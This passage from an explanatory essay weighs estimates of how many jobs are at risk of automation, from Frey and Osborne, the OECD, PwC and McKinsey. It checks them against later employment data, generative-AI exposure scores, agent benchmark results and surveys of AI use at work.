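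Osborne and Frey replied to the Mannheim and OECD studies in April 2018. They found it hard to believe that truck drivers' tasks vary enough to explain the gap between 14 and 47 per cent, and they complained that the OECD had not published the spread of risk within each occupation. The think tank Policy Network suggests instead that workers specialise in niches within their occupation that are hard to automate. Accounting for such differences between workers lowered the high-risk share by 29 points in the 2017 Mannheim article, but by only 8 in the Austrian study.

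Frey and Osborne also argued that firms would simplify work to suit new machines. Farm labourers in 1900 did somewhat different tasks depending on soil and weather, yet in rich countries nearly all of them eventually adopted the tractor. This is probably their best argument. If a machine can do the routine part of four clerks' jobs, the employer may give all the remaining work to one clerk, so the tasks that protect four jobs today would then protect only one. But the argument also applies to Frey and Osborne's own estimate, because their experts judged tasks as people did them at the time. It suggests that every estimate based on current tasks may be too low, and it doesn't particularly support 47 per cent.

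Their third objection was to the use of workers' traits as inputs. In the Mannheim study, they wrote, a female taxi driver with a PhD is less likely to lose her job to a self-driving car than a man who has driven a taxi for decades. The objection is right in principle, because the car can do the same work whoever was driving before. But sex made little difference in practice. For a worker with a 50 per cent probability of automation, the study's coefficients imply that being a woman lowers the probability by less than 1 percentage point, while having a high rather than low level of education lowers it by about 12.

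Osborne and Frey suggested that the OECD study's figure might be higher because it left out demographic traits. PwC included workers' education and still put 38 per cent of US jobs at high risk, which makes that explanation less convincing. Using such traits can distort the results for particular workers without making the total low.

Finally, Osborne and Frey said that their model was better than the OECD's at predicting labels hidden from it, as measured by the AUC. The AUC is a fair test of how well each model ranks occupations, but it does not measure how many jobs are at high risk. A model could rank every occupation correctly, and so have a perfect AUC, while giving all of them probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6, which would put no job above the cut-off. Distinguishing between workers in the same occupation also cannot improve a model's AUC, because those workers all share one label.

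The headline figure depends heavily on the choice of cut-off. The OECD study put 14 per cent of jobs above a 70 per cent probability of automation and another 32 per cent between 50 and 70 per cent. With a cut-off of 50 per cent, its headline would have been 46 per cent, almost the same as Frey and Osborne's. Osborne and Frey noted that the median job in the OECD study had a 48 per cent probability of automation.

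Osborne and Frey did not mention PwC, but several of their objections apply to it. PwC used workers' education to judge their jobs, relied on the same broad occupation codes as the Mannheim study and did not account for firms reorganising work. Osborne and Frey also asked the Mannheim and OECD researchers to publish their data, as they had done themselves. PwC could reasonably be asked to do the same, since outsiders cannot tell how much of the rise from 10 to 30 per cent came from better information about jobs and how much from a closer fit to Frey and Osborne's scores.

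## Have work and technology since moved as the estimates implied?

Researchers can now compare the estimates with more than a decade of employment data, but few of the dates attached to them have arrived. Frey and Osborne's "decade or two" would end between about 2023 and 2033, and McKinsey took their figure to cover perhaps the next decade or two. PwC's own estimate runs to the mid-2030s, and McKinsey's main scenario, even after revision, has half of work activities automated only by 2045. Only the first of PwC's three waves, covering 3 per cent of jobs by the early 2020s, is clearly due. A change that small would be hard to distinguish from the ordinary growth and decline of occupations.

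Employment data also cannot refute a claim about what machines are able to do. A job may survive because the machine costs too much, or because lower prices bring in more customers. In *Behind the headline number*, the Melbourne economists Coelli and Borland (2019) therefore asked only whether occupations with higher risk scores grew more slowly than others. They reasoned that if technology shapes employment and the scores capture what technology can do, the scores should explain at least some of the difference in growth.

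Comparing the estimates with what has happened since is a fair test of whether the scores help anyone choose a career or plan a training scheme. A claim about feasibility can be correct and still fail this test. Frey and Osborne wrote that a similar estimate made in 1900 would probably have produced a similar figure, since over 40 per cent of the workforce was then in agriculture and less than 2 per cent is now. But that decline took most of a century, so the estimate would have been little help to a young farm worker deciding whether to leave.

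### Risk scores and later employment

Besides Coelli and Borland, two groups have tested Frey and Osborne's scores. ITIF, a US think tank that favours new technology, did so in 2022, and Broady, Dunson and Barr did so in *Rethinking Automation Risk* (2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. The OECD tested the PIAAC-based measure from its 2018 study in *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021). In 2022 Michael Handel of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics instead followed the occupations that well-known writings on automation had used as examples.

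| Study | What it tested | Sample | Period | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coelli and Borland | Frey and Osborne's scores | 701 US occupations | 2013–18 | High risk +7.4%, others +10.9% |
| ITIF | Frey and Osborne's scores | US occupations | 2013–21 | Correlation of 0.26 between higher risk and weaker growth |
| Broady and colleagues | Frey and Osborne's scores | 70 US occupations | 2019–24 | High risk −3%, medium −6%, low +8% |
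| OECD | PIAAC-based risk | 38 occupational groups in 21 countries | 2012–19 | Riskier half +6%, safer half +18% |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | Occupations cited as examples | 27 US occupations | 2008–18 | +7.5%, all jobs +6.6% |

None of these studies tests McKinsey's ratings or PwC's estimates for individual workers.

In Coelli and Borland's data, the gap in growth between high-risk occupations and the rest could have been due to chance. If there were no real difference, a gap at least that large would appear about 15 per cent of the time. The full range of scores gave a clearer result than the 0.7 cut-off. Over the five years, an occupation with a probability of 1 grew by about 6.6 percentage points less than one with a probability of 0, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.006). Even so, the scores accounted for only 2.4 per cent of the variation in growth between occupations.

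Coelli and Borland then checked whether the scores add anything to the older division between routine and non-routine work, which Frey and Osborne had called inadequate. They sorted occupations into four groups by whether the work was routine or non-routine and cognitive or manual. Employment in routine cognitive occupations, mostly office and sales work, grew by about 1 per cent, compared with 11 or 12 per cent in the other three groups. When they added the groups to the regression, the effect of the scores fell to 2.7 points and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The two classifications overlap heavily. Frey and Osborne had rated 81 per cent of routine cognitive employment as high risk, but only 12 per cent of employment among managers, professionals and technicians.

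Coelli and Borland concluded that the scores add nothing to a forecast. Their evidence supports this for 2013 to 2018, although when they replaced the four groups with an index of how routine each occupation is, neither the index nor the scores were statistically significant. The period also limits the conclusion, because Frey and Osborne designed their scores to predict automation beyond routine work, and such scores can improve a forecast only once machines start doing that work on a large scale.

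Frey and Osborne's bottleneck argument may have predicted occupations' growth slightly better than their scores did, which tended to be higher for jobs that need more dexterity. Coelli and Borland found that occupations in the bottom third for perception and manipulation grew by 6.3 points less than those in the middle third, as the argument predicts, but the top third did no better than the middle.

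The risk scores for some occupations were badly wrong, in both directions. Frey and Osborne rated personal care aides high risk, but the number of aides nearly doubled, from 1.14 million in 2013 to over 2 million in 2018. ITIF pointed out that employment of insurance underwriters, who have one of the highest scores, grew by 16.4 per cent by the end of 2021, while recreational therapists, who have the lowest, lost 8.9 per cent of their jobs. A correlation of 0.26 means that the scores account for about 7 per cent of the variation, which is a weak relationship.

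Broady and colleagues found actual losses in the high-risk group, but their averages weight every occupation equally, whatever its size. Employment of models, whom Frey and Osborne scored at 0.98, rose by 131 per cent. Without models, the high-risk average falls from −3 to about −6 per cent, the same as the medium-risk average. The low-risk group still did clearly better than either. The period starts just before the pandemic, and Broady and colleagues do not claim that automation caused the differences.

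The OECD's 12-point gap between the riskier and safer halves is the largest in the table, and the OECD called its risk estimates good predictors of employment growth. The safer half includes computing professionals, whose numbers rose by 51 per cent, so part of the gap reflects which industries were expanding. Food preparation assistants had the highest estimated risk but were among the fastest-growing groups. Comparing whole countries, the OECD found no sign that higher risk led to slower employment growth, perhaps because automation raised productivity, lowered prices and so increased demand.

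It also found that 74 per cent of workers with little education were in the riskier half of occupations in 2012, compared with 13 per cent of highly educated ones. The less educated workers' employment rate nevertheless kept pace with that of other groups, largely because their share of the working-age population fell by 4 percentage points in seven years. Slow job growth in risky occupations can therefore do little visible harm while fewer people are looking for such work.

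Handel's 27 occupations grew slightly faster than employment as a whole, but almost all of their net growth came from three: fast-food and counter workers, customer service representatives, and labourers who move freight and stock. The number of telemarketers fell by 51 per cent and the number of computer programmers by 41 per cent. A decade earlier, the Bureau had projected growth of 7.8 per cent for the whole set, very close to the actual 7.5 per cent, but it had expected the number of telemarketers to fall by only 11 per cent and the number of programmers by only 3 per cent.

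Handel also calculated that losing 47 per cent of jobs over 20 years would require employment to shrink by about a quarter each decade. Between 1999 and 2018, only 15 per cent of occupations, with 9 per cent of jobs, declined that fast. In *Reassessing the impact of artificial intelligence on employment*, Handel (2026) later compared both the Bureau's projections and the 47 per cent with employment from 2010 to 2023 and found strong support for gradual change. This is good evidence against mass job loss so far, but weaker evidence against Frey and Osborne, because they did not forecast a loss of 47 per cent.

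Studies of the whole labour market since ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 reach similar conclusions. Rogelberg (2026), in *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it*, reported that the Yale Budget Lab found no disruption from AI in the job figures. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* qualifies its headline with "for now".

### Which work turned out to be exposed

Frey and Osborne, McKinsey and PwC all treated creative, social and highly educated work as relatively safe. Generative AI has changed that ranking. In 2025 Kiran Tomlinson and colleagues analysed 200,000 conversations with Microsoft's assistant Copilot and gave each occupation an "AI applicability" score, reflecting how much of its work people successfully used Copilot for. Broady and colleagues compared these scores with Frey and Osborne's.

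| Occupation | Frey and Osborne's probability | AI applicability | Employment, 2019–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 0.99 | 0.40 | −51% |
| Cement masons | 0.94 | 0.01 | +5% |
| Roofers | 0.90 | 0.01 | +5% |
| Interpreters and translators | 0.38 | 0.49 | −9% |
| Mathematicians | 0.047 | 0.39 | −16% |
| Writers and authors | 0.038 | 0.45 | +4% |
| Oral surgeons | 0.004 | 0.03 | +15% |

Of the 16 low-risk occupations in the sample, 12 have high applicability scores, compared with 15 of the 36 high-risk ones. The sample contains only occupations from the two ends of the Copilot ranking, so these shares do not describe the whole workforce. The scores are also based on a chatbot, so they do not measure what robots can do in physical work such as roofing.

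Up to 2024, employment had not followed the new ranking of occupations. Jobs in the occupations with the highest applicability grew by 4 per cent from 2019, to about 8.6 million, while jobs in those with the lowest fell by about 1 per cent. Translators may be an early exception. Their number grew by 49 per cent between 2008 and 2018 in Handel's figures, before the fall shown above, which comes from a different data series.

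In their 2024 journal article *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, Frey and Osborne asked whether they had underestimated the near-term scope of automation. In 2013 they had considered journalists, software engineers and art directors low risk. They now conceded that machines could do many social tasks that didn't require physical presence, and suggested as a rule of thumb that AI can potentially do any task people can do remotely. They expected telemarketers, travel agents and call-centre operators to disappear, but thought that long-standing relationships built on meeting in person would remain human.

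They made a similar distinction within creative work. AI could recombine existing ideas, they argued, for example into another Batman plot, but could not make the conceptual leap behind a film such as *The Seventh Seal*. They changed their minds least about physical work. Robots still did best in places that engineers had simplified for them, such as warehouses, and fabricated output is far more dangerous in a driverless car than in a chatbot.

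Broady and colleagues go further and conclude that technology has narrowed or removed many of the 2013 bottlenecks. They cite an experiment in which language models answered 82 per cent of questions correctly on tests of emotional intelligence, compared with about 56 per cent for people, and Boston Dynamics' humanoid robot Atlas, which can recover after dropping an object and doesn't need special training for each task. These results show that the bottlenecks have weakened. But choosing the right answer about somebody's feelings is easier than calming an angry customer, and a robot that can pick up what it drops may still be too slow or expensive to use.

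PwC's predicted order of automation has held up better in one respect. PwC expected physical work in changing surroundings to be automated last, and software has advanced much faster than robots. But it also expected simple calculation and form-filling to be automated well before complex work, whereas the same language models can fill in forms, draft articles and write code.

Frey and Osborne also thought that generative AI would threaten pay more than the number of jobs. They compared it with Uber, where satellite navigation let people who did not know a city drive passengers around it. Drivers' hourly earnings fell by 10 per cent when Uber arrived, according to research by Frey and others. AI might likewise let average writers and designers compete with better ones. The wage figures do not show this yet. Between 2019 and 2024 average pay, unadjusted for inflation, rose by 22 per cent in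 the occupations with the highest AI applicability, only slightly less than the 25 per cent in those with the lowest.

In the same article, Frey and Osborne used their earlier argument about firms reorganising work to criticise methods like McKinsey's. They wrote that anyone who had judged lamplighters by the share of their tasks that machines could do would have called the job safe, because no machine could carry a ladder and climb a lamp post. But electric lights controlled from a substation made those tasks unnecessary.

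### What machines can do and what firms use

The Remote Labor Index comes closer than employment data to testing Frey and Osborne's question of whether machines can do all of a piece of work. Mazeika and colleagues (*Remote Labor Index*, October 2025) gave AI agents real, paid freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

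Scores for whole projects can rise this quickly because one bad step can ruin the result. Suppose an agent must get all ten steps of a project right, with the same independent chance of success at each step. Raising that chance from 69 to 91.5 per cent would lift the success rate for whole projects from about 2.5 to 41 per cent. Frey and Osborne suspected in their reappraisal that language models were already near their upper limit, but this has turned out to be wrong.

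A freelance project is narrower than most jobs. It can be done remotely and has a clear end, while most jobs also involve colleagues, interruptions and work that nobody has written down. At a success rate of 41 per cent, someone also has to find and redo the 59 per cent of projects that fail.

Use has spread more slowly. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), although the share is above 60 per cent among computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that, in the third quarter, 53 per cent of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 per cent used it daily. Use seems to follow exposure. An OpenAI study of more than 900 occupations, reported by Morningstar in 2026, found that people used ChatGPT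 three times as much in the jobs most at risk of automation. High exposure does not mean that a job is at risk in the short term, according to the study.

These surveys count users of AI rather than hours of work, so they cannot show how close automation has come to McKinsey's estimate of half of all work activities. A firm counts as a user whether one person drafts letters with a chatbot or AI has replaced its whole call centre.
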